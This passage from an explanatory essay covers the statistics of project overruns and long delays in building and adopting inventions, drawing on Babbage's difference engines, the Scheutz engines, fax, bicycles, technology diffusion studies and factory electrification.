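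The gap between the mean and the median grows with the uncertainty. Suppose the ratio of actual to estimated time is lognormal with a median of 1, and its natural logarithm has a standard deviation of 1. About two thirds of tasks will then take between 0.37 and 2.7 times their estimates. The mean ratio is e^(1/2), or about 1.65, and one task in ten will take more than e^1.28, or about 3.6, times its estimate.

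Suppose a plan consists of ten such tasks, one after another, each with an estimate of one week. The planner adds up the estimates and promises ten weeks. But these estimates are medians, and the expected duration is the sum of the means, which is 16.5 weeks. If the tasks are independent, the team has an even chance of finishing within about 15 weeks, and would need to allow around 25 weeks to be 90% sure. It has only about one chance in eight of finishing within ten weeks, even though each developer gave a fair estimate.

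Doing the tasks at the same time shortens the plan but makes the project even less likely to finish on time. Suppose ten people each take one task, the project needs all ten, and the planned time is one week. If each task has an even chance of finishing within the week, the chance that all ten do is 1 in 1,024. The median wait for the slowest task is about four and a half weeks.

A single uncertain task can account for much of a project's expected time. In Bernhardsson's example, seven tasks each have a median duration of one week. Three have a log standard deviation of 0.5, three have 1 and one has 2. Together they take an average of 15.7 weeks, of which the most uncertain task accounts for 7.4. A planner would do better to investigate that task than to refine the other six estimates.

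Cost estimators face a similar problem when they add up the most likely cost of each part. The sum is almost certain to be too low for space and other high-technology projects, according to Book (2004).

Bernhardsson tested his idea on a set of software estimates he found online. The median ratio of actual to estimated time was exactly 1 and the mean was 1.81. His statistical fit also implied that the average task would take infinitely long. He calls the underlying model a big "if", and the infinite average depends on extending the fitted curve far beyond any delay in the data.

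Other task records only partly support him. In *A conversation around the analysis of the SiP effort estimation dataset*, Jones and Cullum (2019) examined about 10,000 estimates by 22 developers at a company called SiP. Tasks estimated at one hour fit the theory well, taking a median of one hour and a mean of 1.4. But tasks estimated at 100 hours took an average of only 63. Cullum, who ran the company, explains that his developers had learned to add a margin of 5% to 20% after facing angry clients at their desks.

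Jones and Nichols (2021), in *The CESAW dataset*, found a similar pattern in 61,817 tasks from 45 projects. By their fitted formula, a task estimated at an hour typically took about 49 minutes. So developers do not always estimate the median correctly, and they may overestimate it for larger tasks. But if the mean task time is higher than the median, the whole plan can still run late even when nobody has been optimistic about any single task.

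### How one fault spreads

The calculation for ten tasks treats each delay as independent, but in a real project a fault in one part often creates work in other parts. Flyvbjerg and colleagues propose this interdependence as the cause of the fat tail and illustrate it with a computer simulation.

Their simulated project has 300 components, each costing one unit. Of these, 148 have no connections through which they can pass on a fault, and 150 have between one and five. One component has 25 connections and another has 75. In each run, a randomly chosen component goes over budget by between 0.1 and 280 units. Every component it connects to goes over by the same amount, as does every component those connect to, and so on until there are no more connections to follow.

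Suppose a fault makes one component cost ten units instead of one. If that component has no connections, the project costs 309 units instead of 300, an overrun of 3%. If the same fault occurs in the component with 75 connections, at least 76 components cost ten units each, and the total rises to at least 984, an overrun of at least 228%.

In 5,000 runs of the simulation, the largest overruns roughly followed a power law, but the fit began only at about 29 times the budget, compared with twice the budget in the real data. The researchers also chose how many highly connected components to include, and took the maximum size of a fault from the worst project in their own data. The simulation shows that connections between components can produce a fat tail, but not that they caused the one in the data.

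The simulation also measures cost rather than delay, and the two can grow at different rates. If a fault stops 75 teams for three weeks, the company pays for 225 team-weeks of lost work, but the project may finish only three weeks late. Long delays are more likely when repairs have to happen in sequence, as when engineers can't test one component until they have fixed another, and then find a fault in that one too. Five such repairs of three weeks each would add 15 weeks. This difference between how costs and delays add up may partly explain why extreme delays are rarer than extreme costs in the real data.

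Engineers can limit the damage by deciding in advance how the parts will connect, so that a change to one part doesn't force changes to the rest. Ansar and Flyvbjerg consider this an important advantage of repeatable designs. They give the example of a computer, whose owner can replace the graphics card without rebuilding the machine.

### Why a late project will probably be later still

If the fat tail follows a power law, the longer a project has been running, the longer one should expect it to continue. Being a year behind schedule is therefore not a sign that a project is nearly finished.

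Let T be the project's total duration, and suppose that beyond some duration m the chance of lasting longer than s is (m/s)ᵃ. If the project is still running at time t, the chance that it will still be running at a later time s is

P(T > s, given T > t) = (m/s)ᵃ ÷ (m/t)ᵃ = (t/s)ᵃ.

The starting point m has cancelled out, so only the time already spent matters. To find the expected remaining time, we add up this chance over all later times:

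expected remaining time = ∫ₜ^∞ (t/s)ᵃ ds = t/(a − 1).

This holds only if a is greater than 1, because otherwise the expected remaining time is infinite. With the exponent of 2.3 from the IT schedules, the expected remaining time is t/1.3, or about 77% of the time already spent. A project estimated at 12 months that is still running after 24 will therefore need another 18.5 months on average. The chance (t/s)ᵃ falls to one half when s is about 1.35t, so the project has an even chance of finishing within another eight and a half months. The average is higher than this median because some projects will take far longer.

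The table below compares this power law with a bell curve (mean 12 months, standard deviation 3 months) and a lognormal distribution (median 12 months, log standard deviation 1, the same spread as in the ten-task example).

| Months already spent | Expected months left, bell curve | Expected months left, lognormal | Expected months left, power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.6 | 22.5 | 11.5 |
| 18 | 1.1 | 23.8 | 13.8 |
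| 24 | 0.7 | 26.3 | 18.5 |
| 36 | 0.4 | 31.0 | 27.7 |

Under the bell curve, long durations become rare so quickly that any project still running is probably about to finish. Under the lognormal and the power law, the expected remaining time increases the longer a project has run. It starts higher under the lognormal because that distribution's spread is so wide, but it grows more slowly than under the power law, where it rises in proportion to the time already spent.

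The expected time left on a project can grow even if nothing is going wrong inside it. Suppose a company starts 80 simple projects, each with a 50% chance of finishing in any given quarter, and 20 hard ones, each with a 10% chance. A simple project takes two quarters on average and a hard one takes ten, so the average for all 100 is 3.6. After a year, about five simple projects and 13 hard ones are still running, and the average time left is 7.8 quarters. The average has risen because most of the simple projects have finished, not because any project has become harder. A project that has been delayed for a long time was probably one of the hard ones from the start.

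The schedule data support the general pattern better than the exact formula. Flyvbjerg and colleagues could not rule out a power law for their 962 schedules, but this is weak evidence for one, because other distributions might fit just as well. They compared the power law with a lognormal only for costs, where the power law fitted better. Little's smaller sample of schedules looked lognormal. Under either distribution, the expected remaining time is longer for a very late project than for a slightly late one, but how much longer depends on the distribution. Both samples also contain only finished projects, so the formula does not account for the chance of cancellation.

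Individual tasks show a similar pattern. In one large project, Jones and Nichols counted how many days developers needed for tasks that they did not finish on the first day. The counts followed two power laws, with the slope changing after about nine working days. Both slopes were so shallow that, if they continued forever, the average task length would be infinite. They cannot continue forever, because tasks end when the project does, if not before. Nichols, who had coached teams like these, says that a task still open after a couple of weeks was usually too big or stuck waiting for something.

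A manager with a late project also has to decide whether to continue. In *σ-driven project management*, Bernhardsson (2022) calculates when to stop under the lognormal model. He assumes that all projects are worth the same if they succeed, that another project almost as promising is available, and that the team learns nothing about its progress until it finishes. With a log standard deviation of 1, the team should give up at 320% of the originally estimated time, and it will finish 88% of its projects. With a log standard deviation of 1.4, it should give up at 72%, before the project is late, and will finish 41%.

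Most teams know more than the model assumes. If only a routine final test remains, the project may be nearly finished, however late it is. A project could still need a long time, even before its deadline, if the engineers can't say why the main component fails.

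## Babbage's engine and other designs that waited a century or more

Charles Babbage never finished his first calculating engine, so statistics on finished projects leave it out. After ten years of work he had about half the parts and no machine. The usual explanation is that the workshops of his day could not make the parts accurately enough. In *Redeeming Charles Babbage's Mechanical Computer*, the curator Doron Swade found no evidence for this from Babbage's own time. He also tested the explanation by leading the Science Museum's project to build one of Babbage's engines. The museum's engine works, but that settles only part of the question, because a machine that engineers can build may still fail for lack of funding.

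### What a difference engine computes

Before electronic computers, navigators, bankers and astronomers relied on printed tables of logarithms and other functions. People calculated the entries, copied them out and set them in type, making mistakes at every stage. Swade cites a writer who in 1834 counted 3,700 acknowledged errors in 40 volumes of tables, and some of the corrections were also wrong. Babbage wanted a machine that would calculate the entries and press them into a mould for making printing plates, so that nobody had to copy a figure.

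His engines used the method of differences, which replaces multiplication with addition. The table below applies it to the cubes. Each first difference is the gap between one cube and the next, each second difference is the gap between one first difference and the next, and so on.

| x | x³ | First difference | Second difference | Third difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 12 | 6 |
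| 2 | 8 | 19 | 18 | 6 |
| 3 | 27 | 37 | 24 | 6 |
| 4 | 64 | 61 | 30 | 6 |

The third difference is always 6, so anyone who knows the top row can fill in the rest. Each other number is the sum of the number above it and the number to the right of that one. For example, the cube of 2 is 1 + 7 = 8, and the first difference beside it is 7 + 12 = 19. The nth difference of a polynomial of degree n is constant, so a machine with n + 1 columns of number wheels can tabulate the polynomial using only addition.

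Logarithms and sines are not polynomials, but a polynomial can match them closely over a short stretch of a table, though somebody must still work out the starting row for each stretch. Wilkes (1991), in *Babbage's Expectations for his Engines*, argues that this left a great deal of work for people and that Babbage exaggerated in saying the engine calculated tables. Wilkes, a computer pioneer who had joined a committee of table-makers in 1938, adds that differences are also a quick way to find errors in an existing table. If a printer sets the cube of 3 as 28 instead of 27, four of the third differences change from 6 to 7, 3, 9 and 5, which is easy to spot. Babbage and his contemporaries seem to have made little use of this check.

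### Ten years on the first engine

Babbage built a small model of his Difference Engine in 1822. In July 1823 he met the Chancellor of the Exchequer, who agreed to advance him £1,500. Harris Nicolas, in *Statement Relative to the Difference Engine*, an account based on Babbage's own papers, reports that Babbage expected to finish in two years, or three at most, and thought the engine might cost £3,000 to £5,000. Nobody took minutes of the meeting, and Babbage left believing that the government wanted the engine and would see that he lost no money on it. The Chancellor later would not admit to any understanding that more money would follow.

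Babbage hired Joseph Clement, one of the best toolmakers of the time, to make the parts. By May 1829 the project had cost nearly £7,000, and work stopped for about a year because Babbage could not tell from Clement's bills whether the charges were fair. The government then declared the engine its own property and agreed to pay for it once independent engineers had checked each bill. In March 1833 Clement stopped work again over compensation for moving to new fireproof workshops beside Babbage's house, and never resumed. He had made about 12,000 of the 25,000 parts and assembled some 2,000 of them into a demonstration piece, which still works. When Clement stopped, the project had lasted more than three times as long as Babbage's longest estimate.

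In *Analysis of Expenditure on Difference Engine No. 1*, Roberts found from the surviving accounts that the engineering had cost £15,288 and the buildings another £2,190. The engineering cost three times Babbage's highest estimate and produced half the parts. For comparison, the steam locomotive John Bull cost £784 in 1831. Roberts also found that the government eventually paid for nearly all of the engine. Babbage advanced money from time to time, but he did not spend his fortune on it, as a common story claims he did.

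Historians disagree about who was to blame. The Computer History Museum's *Joseph Clement* describes a suspicion that Clement dragged out the work to expand his business, and one of his workmen wrote to Babbage saying so. *Ideas Embodied in Metal* (2019), a history of the engine's surviving pieces, reports Babbage's complaint that Clement had one lathe in a small kitchen when Babbage hired him and a converted chapel full of workshops by the end. Roberts thinks slow payment may have been the main cause of the quarrel. Clement had to finance most of the work himself while unpaid engineers and then Treasury auditors examined his bills, and he later asked for quarterly accounts instead of six-monthly ones. Both explanations could be right, because the project had no budget or completion date. Clement therefore had little reason to hurry, and the Treasury could not tell how much more it would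 have to pay.

While the parts lay idle, Babbage designed a programmable machine, the Analytical Engine, which he never built either. In 1842 the prime minister, Robert Peel, asked two leading astronomers whether the first engine was worth finishing, at a possible further cost of £16,000. George Airy thought it a waste of public money. John Herschel, a friend of Babbage's, saw benefits for science but thought the government should weigh them against the cost. Peel's government cancelled the project. Babbage took proposals for funding his newer designs to Peel that November, but the two argued and Babbage walked out without presenting them, according to *Babbage, Charles* (Swade, 2004).

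### The second design and the museum's engine

Between 1847 and 1849 Babbage used what he had learned from the Analytical Engine to design a simpler difference engine. Difference Engine No. 2 calculates to 31 digits, ten more than he had planned for the first engine, with about a third as many parts. He offered the plans to the government in 1852 without success.

In May 1985 Allan Bromley, an Australian computer scientist who had spent years studying the drawings, proposed that the Science Museum build the engine by 26 December 1991, the 200th anniversary of Babbage's birth. The museum knew that Babbage had failed and still underestimated the work. A small test section that should have taken one year took four, Swade recalled in *The building of a time machine* (2000). The drawings contained errors, and upheaval at the museum forced the team to restart the project twice. IBM offered to pay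 for the whole engine and then withdrew. In June 1990 the engineering company that was about to sign the manufacturing contract went bankrupt, and the museum hired the company's two Babbage engineers the next day.

The team left out the printer to meet the anniversary deadline and finished assembling the calculating section in May 1991. But the engine kept jamming, and it had not yet completed a full calculation when visitors saw it at the exhibition that summer. It did so on 29 November, producing the first 100 entries in a table of seventh powers.

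Sources date the printer to either 2000 or 2002. *Prehistoric printer*, a June 2000 news report in Plus, says the museum unveiled it that April, and Printweek's *How Charles Babbage invented computer printing* also dates its construction to 2000. The Science Museum Group says the museum completed the printer and added it to the engine in 2002, and Swade's *Babbage Engine* (2023) gives 2002 for the whole machine. The museum probably had a printer to show the public in 2000 and a complete working engine in 2002, so 2002 is the better date for the finished design. The engine took 17 years instead of the six and a half or so in Bromley's proposal, an overrun of roughly 160%.

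### What the modern engine proves

The engine would not have worked as Babbage drew it. The mechanism for carrying a ten to the next column turned the wrong way, and nothing locked the number wheels in place after the operator had set the starting values. Swade's team also doubted that anyone could turn the handle, so they added a gear that made the handle four times easier to turn but the engine four times slower. They corrected the faults using only devices available to Babbage, and none of the faults affected the principle of the machine. Babbage could probably have corrected them too, but that would have taken time and money not included in any estimate.

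There is good evidence against the usual explanation that parts could not be made precisely enough. Bromley and a colleague measured parts that Clement made for the first engine and found that copies of the same part differed by no more than two thousandths of an inch. According to the Computer History Museum's *A Modern Sequel*, the museum's engineers took care never to exceed the precision that Babbage could have achieved.

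The engine is much weaker evidence of what building one would have cost in 1850. The museum used modern machine tools, and it welded parts that Babbage would have forged. The calculating section has 4,000 parts but only about 1,000 different designs, so automatic machines saved a lot of labour, although the engineers still had to adjust supposedly identical parts by hand. Swade puts the cost of this section at just under £300,000. Tech Monitor reported £750,000 when the exhibition opened, perhaps for the whole project.

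Clement's bills came to about £14,000, or roughly £1.17 for each part he made. At that rate, as a rough guess, the 8,000 parts of Difference Engine No. 2 and its printer would have cost about £9,400. Better machine tools might have lowered the price by 1850, but Babbage's record with estimates is a reason for caution. Roberts reports that borrowers in the 1820s and 1830s paid about 5% interest and that an unskilled London labourer earned about £1 a week. The interest on £9,400 would have been £470 a year, or the wages of about nine labourers. To be worth buying, the engine would have had to save at least that much every year.

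### The Scheutz engines

A cheaper difference engine did go on sale in the 1850s. Georg Scheutz, a Stockholm publisher, read about Babbage's work in the 1830s, and his teenage son Edvard began building a metal model in 1837. By 1843 they had a small working engine that printed its results. It had a wooden frame, and they built it with simple hand tools and a primitive lathe.

Georg Scheutz and his son Edvard completed a full-sized metal difference engine in 1853 with a grant from the Swedish government, according to Merzbach's *Georg Scheutz and the First Printing Calculator* (1977). It handled 15-digit numbers and four orders of difference, compared with 31 digits and seven orders in Babbage's second design. Merzbach points out that the usual explanations for Babbage's failure, such as hostile officials or inadequate technology, do not account for the success of Georg Scheutz, who was neither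 a mathematician nor an engineer but still got his machine built, sold and used.

Babbage promoted the Swedish engine generously, and it won a gold medal at the Paris exhibition of 1855. But Urbain Leverrier, director of the Paris Observatory, thought his well-organised team of human calculators was at least as efficient. The Scheutzes eventually sold the engine for £1,000 to the Dudley Observatory in Albany, New York, which paid with a local merchant's donation. The British government bought a second one for £1,200, less than it had cost to make. Edvard and his English manufacturer offered more engines at £2,000 each but found no buyers. Father and son both died bankrupt, according to the Computer History Museum's *Georg & Edvard Scheutz*.

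The engines did useful work but saved little. In 1858 the Albany engine calculated tables of the orbit of Mars for the US Nautical Almanac, whose superintendent admired it but was not convinced it was cheaper than ordinary methods. The London engine helped produce the English Life Table of 1864, which insurers used to set premiums. William Farr, the statistician in charge, said it had lived up to his expectations, but its parts sometimes slipped and it needed skilled operators.

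Wilkes concludes that the difference engine failed even though it did exactly what its designers intended, and that the government was therefore right to stop paying Babbage in 1842. This is persuasive, although the Swedish Scheutz engines were an imperfect test of Babbage's because they lacked his devices for making the machine jam rather than give a wrong answer. A quarrel in which Dudley Observatory's trustees fired its director also cut short the trial in Albany. Merzbach says that staff rarely used the engine afterwards, while the observatory's *No Longer in the Collection* says that it served the observatory well for the first half of its life.

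By the 1850s, the main obstacle was demand. At 5%, the interest on £2,000 was £100 a year, about what two labourers earned, yet no observatory, insurer or government wanted a third engine. A more reliable machine from Babbage might have attracted a few more customers, but probably not at nearly five times the price. Babbage's first engine, by contrast, had a paying customer for ten years but failed for lack of a workable contract.

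In the 1930s, according to Wilkes, L. J. Comrie of the British Nautical Almanac Office mechanised the method of differences on an accounting machine with six registers. Unlike Babbage's engine, the machine could also calculate differences from figures that an operator typed in, which revealed errors in a table. Its manufacturer sold it to businesses for bookkeeping, so the table-makers did not have to pay for its development. They had a suitable machine about 110 years after Babbage's first model and some 60 years before the museum finished the calculating section of his second design. By 1991 nobody needed a difference engine to make tables, and the museum built the second design to mark an anniversary.

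### Leonardo's aerial screw

In the late 1480s Leonardo da Vinci drew a spiral sail of starched linen, nearly ten metres across, and wrote that it would climb through the air if turned fast enough. Practical helicopters first flew in the 1930s, about 450 years later. Leonardo had no source of power other than muscle, and a short calculation shows how inadequate that was. The minimum power needed to hover is

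power = √(W³ ÷ 2ρA),

where W is the weight, ρ is the density of air (1.2 kilograms per cubic metre) and A is the area that the rotor sweeps. Suppose the pilot and machine together had a mass of only 100 kilograms, which means a weight of 981 newtons, and the screw swept 78.5 square metres. They would need at least 2,240 watts. A fit person can keep up about 300 watts for a few minutes. Adding more people would not have helped, because the power needed rises faster than the weight.

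With modern materials, muscle power is just enough to lift a person. In 2013 a Canadian cyclist hovered for 64 seconds in Atlas, a pedal-powered helicopter made largely of carbon fibre. Its four rotors, each about 20 metres across, together swept some 16 times the area of Leonardo's screw. By the formula, the larger area cuts the power needed to lift a given weight to a quarter.

In 2022 engineers at the University of Maryland showed a small drone that flew on four spiral screws like Leonardo's, driven by electric motors. Like the museum's engine, it shows that the design can work, but not that its inventor could have built a useful version. Historians disagree about whether Leonardo meant the screw to carry anyone. He suggested trying a small pasteboard model driven by a spring, and some think he intended it as a stage effect.

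### The fax machine

Alexander Bain, a Scottish clockmaker, patented a way to copy images by telegraph in May 1843. One pendulum swept a contact across raised metal type while another, swinging in time with it at the other end of the wire, marked the same pattern on chemically treated paper. Keeping the pendulums in step was difficult, but later inventors improved the design, and Giovanni Caselli's version ran as a commercial service between Paris and Lyon from 1865 to 1870. Banks used it to check signatures. Ordinary offices did not buy fax machines in large numbers until the 1980s.

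The telegraph was much cheaper for most messages. Under the 1980 fax standard, a page has nearly two million dots, while 300 words of text are about 1,800 characters. A fax machine was worth the extra cost only when the appearance of the page mattered, as with signatures and newspaper photographs.

A fax machine is also useless unless its owner knows someone else with a compatible one. News agencies solved this by installing machines at both ends of their own lines. Other users needed a telephone network that reached nearly every office, permission to connect their machines to it (which a 1968 ruling gave Americans) and a common standard so that machines from different manufacturers could work together. The 1980 standard provided this and cut the time to send a page to about a minute. Demand mattered too. Japanese offices took up fax early, partly because telex machines, which sent typed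 text, handled Japanese writing badly.

### The bicycle and the wheeled suitcase

Some inventions seem to have been delayed only because nobody had thought of them. On 12 June 1817 Karl von Drais rode a wooden machine with two wheels, one behind the other, along a road near Mannheim, pushing himself forward with his feet. Wheelwrights could have built something like it centuries earlier. Perhaps nobody did because it is hard to believe, without trying, that a person can balance on two wheels in line.

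Hans-Erhard Lessing, Drais's biographer, suggests instead that the demand was new. The eruption of Mount Tambora in 1815 ruined harvests the following year and made horses expensive to feed. The timing fits, but Drais had been building human-powered carriages since 1813, so the eruption cannot have prompted his interest in them.

A medieval wheelwright could have made Drais's machine, but it was not very useful. Roads were so rutted that riders took to the footpaths, and several cities banned the machines. Manufacturers added pedals in the 1860s, and the modern layout, with a chain driving the rear wheel, succeeded commercially from 1885. Air-filled tyres followed in 1888. The bicycles that millions of people went on to buy depended on steel tubing, wire spokes and precise bearings, which a medieval wheelwright could not have made.

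British newspapers carried advertisements for strap-on suitcase wheels in the 1940s, decades before Bernard Sadow applied for an American patent on a wheeled suitcase in 1970. The idea was therefore already known, though people often cite it as an obvious one that everyone had missed. Two explanations for its slow adoption both attribute it to low demand. The writer Katrine Marçal argues that men thought it unmanly to wheel a bag and that manufacturers did not expect women to travel alone. Others point out that travellers had less use for wheels before porters became scarce and airports grew large.

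### Why famous cases give no average

All these designs are famous because later events vindicated them. Far more designs never worked, and hardly anyone remembers them. Farr, who had a Scheutz engine in his office, complained in 1862 of "many ingenious and beautiful machines in exhibitions of no practical use whatever".

We also tend to forget designs that inventors built promptly. Martin Wiberg, a Swede, is much less famous than Babbage, although he produced a working difference engine within a few years and Babbage did not. Wiberg wanted to publish interest tables and hoped to use the first Scheutz engine, but it went to Albany. He designed his own desk-sized engine and published the tables in 1860.

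Suppose inventors produce 1,000 designs, of which 600 could never work. Of the other 400, companies build 300 after five years, 90 after 30 years and ten after 150 years. The average wait among the designs that work is

(300 × 5 + 90 × 30 + 10 × 150) ÷ 400 ≈ 14 years,

and most of them wait only five. Somebody who collects stories of inventions ahead of their time will find the ten and conclude that good ideas wait 150 years. The stories also make neglected designs look better than they are. After a century, 610 of the designs remain unbuilt, and only ten of those would work.

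A list of century-long waits also can't include anything designed in the past hundred years, and the length of each wait depends on the dates chosen. The Scheutzes finished their metal engine 67 years after Johann Helfrich von Müller, a German engineer, described a difference machine in 1786, but 31 years after Babbage's 1822 model. The museum finished its machine 153 years after Babbage completed his second design.

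Individual cases are better for finding causes, especially when two of them differ in only a few ways. The Scheutzes sold a machine like Babbage's during his lifetime and at a much lower price, but they found only two buyers, which is evidence that demand was weak. Even a well-understood case, though, cannot show how often weak demand delays inventions, or by how long on average. To measure that, economists need a list of technologies that they did not choose because they were late.

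## From working invention to widespread use

Economists have studied how long technologies take to spread by estimating when major ones, from cotton-spinning machines to mobile networks, reached each country. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covered 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) found an average adoption lag of 42 years for 25 technologies in 139 countries. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), a working paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization, found an average lag of 41 years for 31 technologies, also in 139 countries.

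The studies use similar methods and overlapping data, so their close agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be. Their lists are less biased than a collection of famous late inventions, but they consist of technologies that eventually spread through both rich and poor countries. The average of about 40 years therefore applies to technologies that succeeded, and we can't use it to estimate how likely a new technology is to succeed.

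### Inferring an adoption lag from a diffusion curve

Few countries recorded when somebody first used a tractor or a telephone, but many counted their tractors and telephones year by year. A graph of these counts is called a diffusion curve. Comin and Mestieri use its shape to work out when the technology arrived. The percentage growth in use tends to be high in the first years and lower later, so it is a clue to how long a country has had the technology.

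Suppose someone invented a machine in 1900, and the number in use in any country is proportional to the years since the machine arrived there. In 1950 the number is growing by 20% a year in one country and by 5% in another. The first country must have had the machine for five years, because going from five years' worth of machines to six adds a fifth. Likewise, the second must have had it for 20 years. The machine therefore arrived in the first country in 1945 and in the second in 1930, so the adoption lags are 45 and 30 years. We can work this out without knowing which country has more machines.

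The full model also allows for national income and for steady improvement in the technology. Leaving out income, it is

log of use = a + b·t + c·ln(t − τ − D),

where t is the current year, τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag. A larger D moves the whole curve to the right, since the country reaches every level of use later. A smaller a moves it down, since the country uses the technology less however long it has had it. Comin and Mestieri estimated b and c mainly from the United States, Britain and France, which have the longest records, and assumed that they were the same everywhere. When they let c vary between countries, they found no significant difference in 94% of cases.

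The method works only if the data include some of the early years, when growth is still slowing. Comin and Mestieri could use 65% of their 1,841 country-technology pairs, and Fink and colleagues could use 57% of 2,233. Some of the estimates they kept date a technology's arrival to several years before its invention, so any single lag could easily be wrong by several years.

An adoption lag also ends when a technology arrives, which may be long before most people use it. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use the technologies they have adopted about 53% as intensively as advanced economies do.

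### Lags in the leading countries

A cross-country average poorly predicts when the country leading in a technology will start using it. Only 23% of Fink and colleagues' country-technology pairs come from advanced economies, so their average mostly describes countries that imported the technology later. Their estimates for individual technologies also vary widely between countries.

| Technology | Invention date used | Lag in the fastest tenth of countries (years, at most) | Average lag (years) | Lag in the slowest tenth (years, at least) |
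|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning spindles | 1779 | 35 | 117 | 171 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 1 | 51 | 92 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 19 | 49 | 71 |
| Cars | 1885 | 12 | 39 | 66 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 11 | 14 | 17 |
| Internet | 1983 | 1 | 6 | 9 |

In 1876, a forecaster who used the average wait of 51 years to predict when telephones would reach the United States would have been wrong by about half a century. The average would have been a better guide to when they would reach a typical country.

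Lags have become shorter, especially in poorer countries. According to trends fitted by Fink and colleagues, a technology invented in 1820 typically took 39 years to reach an advanced economy and 94 to reach a developing one. For a technology invented in 1900, the lags were 23 and 35 years, and for one invented in 1980, they were about 13 years in both groups. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito likewise found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (2006) that countries' levels of use converged three times faster for technologies developed since 1925 than for older ones.

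Some of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of dates. Fink and colleagues count solar power from a laboratory cell of 1954 and find an average lag of 56 years. They count 4G mobile networks from their commercial launch in Norway in 2009 and find a lag of two years, which leaves out the time engineers spent developing them. Their data end in 2023, so the longest lag they could record for 4G was 14 years, and countries still without it were left out of the average. They also measure mobile networks by how many people live within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. The acceleration is probably real, since lags also fell among technologies invented before 1990, but including the newest technologies makes it look larger than it is.

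### When to start and stop the clock

Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, measured something closer to widespread use. They timed 13 energy technologies and consumer products, mostly in a single early market such as Denmark for wind power, from the first laboratory prototype until the number in use reached 20% of its peak. The times ranged from 20 years for flat-screen LCD televisions to 69 years for the car, with a median of 32. That median is slightly too low because it counts LED lighting at 24 years, although LEDs had not yet reached the 20% mark. Without them, the median is about 36.

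The researchers were surprised that the car took 69 years, since Americans took to cars quickly in the early twentieth century. But the mark was a fifth of the 2014 total, and Americans had kept buying more cars as the population and incomes grew. They had 258 million household vehicles in 2014, and had first reached a fifth of that, about 52 million, in 1954. Applied in 1954, the same rule would have set the mark at about 11 million vehicles and given a much shorter wait.

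The starting date can matter even more. By the researchers' definition, solar power became widespread in Germany in 2009. This was 18 years after its commercial introduction there, 55 years after the first practical silicon cell and about 130 years after physicists demonstrated the underlying effect in selenium. The 18-year figure is the useful one for an investor with a finished product, while a government deciding whether to fund laboratory research needs a figure closer to 55 years.

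Products that replaced an existing one took a median of 27 years, compared with 35.5 for products that created a new market. The cathode-ray television, for example, took 44 years, more than twice as long as its LCD replacement. The first television sets were useless until somebody broadcast programmes, but that complement was already in place for buyers of LCD sets.

This comparison rests on only nine products, and two of the four new ones, cash cards and video recorders, became widespread in less than 30 years. The cross-country data also suggest that complements, such as wiring, matter. Developing economies use fixed telephones about 28% as intensively as advanced economies. For 4G the figure is 135%, though it measures coverage rather than use. A mobile operator can serve a whole district from a few masts, without running a wire to every house.

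### How factories changed to electric power

The best-known study of complements concerns American factories. In the 1980s economists were puzzled that companies kept buying computers without becoming much more productive. BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* quotes the economist Robert Solow's quip, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." In 1990 the economic historian Paul David replied that electricity had been just as disappointing at first. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* repeats his figures for about 1900, some 20 years after the invention of the light bulb. Only 3% of American homes had electric lighting then, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery.

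Before electricity, a factory usually had one large steam engine or water wheel. It turned long metal shafts hung from the ceilings, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, explains how this arrangement restricted the work. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if that meant carrying materials back and forth between them. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and turning them took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. If the engine broke down, the whole factory could stop.

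American manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electric motors in 1883. The early motors replaced the steam engine and turned the same shafts. In 1895 one motor at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms. Electricity let the mill draw power from a dam some distance upriver, but the factory floor stayed the same.

During the 1890s some companies divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft, so a manager could switch off one department while the others kept working. These companies typically used 20% to 25% less coal, but fuel was only about 0.5% to 3% of production costs. The most they could expect to save on fuel was 25% of 3%, or 0.75% of those costs, so a company with a working steam engine had little reason to switch quickly.

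The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive. It needed five to seven times as much motor capacity, because each motor had to handle its machine's heaviest load, while machines that shared a motor rarely needed full power at once. But it removed the shafts entirely, so managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, and cranes could move materials through the space where the belts had been. Builders could also add a new wing without stopping production to rehang shafts.

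Companies could then redesign the factory. According to David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999), the new factories were often single-storey buildings in which materials moved steadily from one end to the other. They were also cheaper to build because they didn't have to support heavy shafts.

Engineers knew about these advantages early. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, reported that switching to electric drive often raised a factory's output by 20% or 30% with the same machines, floor space and workers. His figures came from manufacturers' own estimates, and the most satisfied manufacturers were probably the most likely to report. But even a tenth of that gain would have been worth more than all the coal saved by the switch.

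Unit drive still took another 20 years to become the usual arrangement, partly because factories first needed redesigned machines and cheap electricity. Toolmakers had built their machines to run from belts, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30% of their models. In 1909 factories generated the power for 64% of their motor capacity themselves, but ten years later they bought the power for 57% of it from utilities, whose large steam turbines made electricity more cheaply.

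Above all, companies needed new buildings. David and Wright argue that replacing an old factory that still worked was usually unprofitable, so companies waited until the investment boom of the 1920s to build fully electric ones. Some older plants kept their line shafts much longer. Devine mentions a shoe factory in Maine that used an electric motor to turn its shafts until 1962.

Electric motors provided 25% of the capacity for driving factory machinery in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929. The 1919 figure overstates the change, because many of those motors were still turning shafts. Productivity followed the redesign of factories more closely than the purchase of motors. David and Wright report that manufacturing output grew by less than 1% a year relative to labour and capital for about three decades, and then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of the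 14 main groups of industries, so a few unusually successful industries cannot explain the acceleration.

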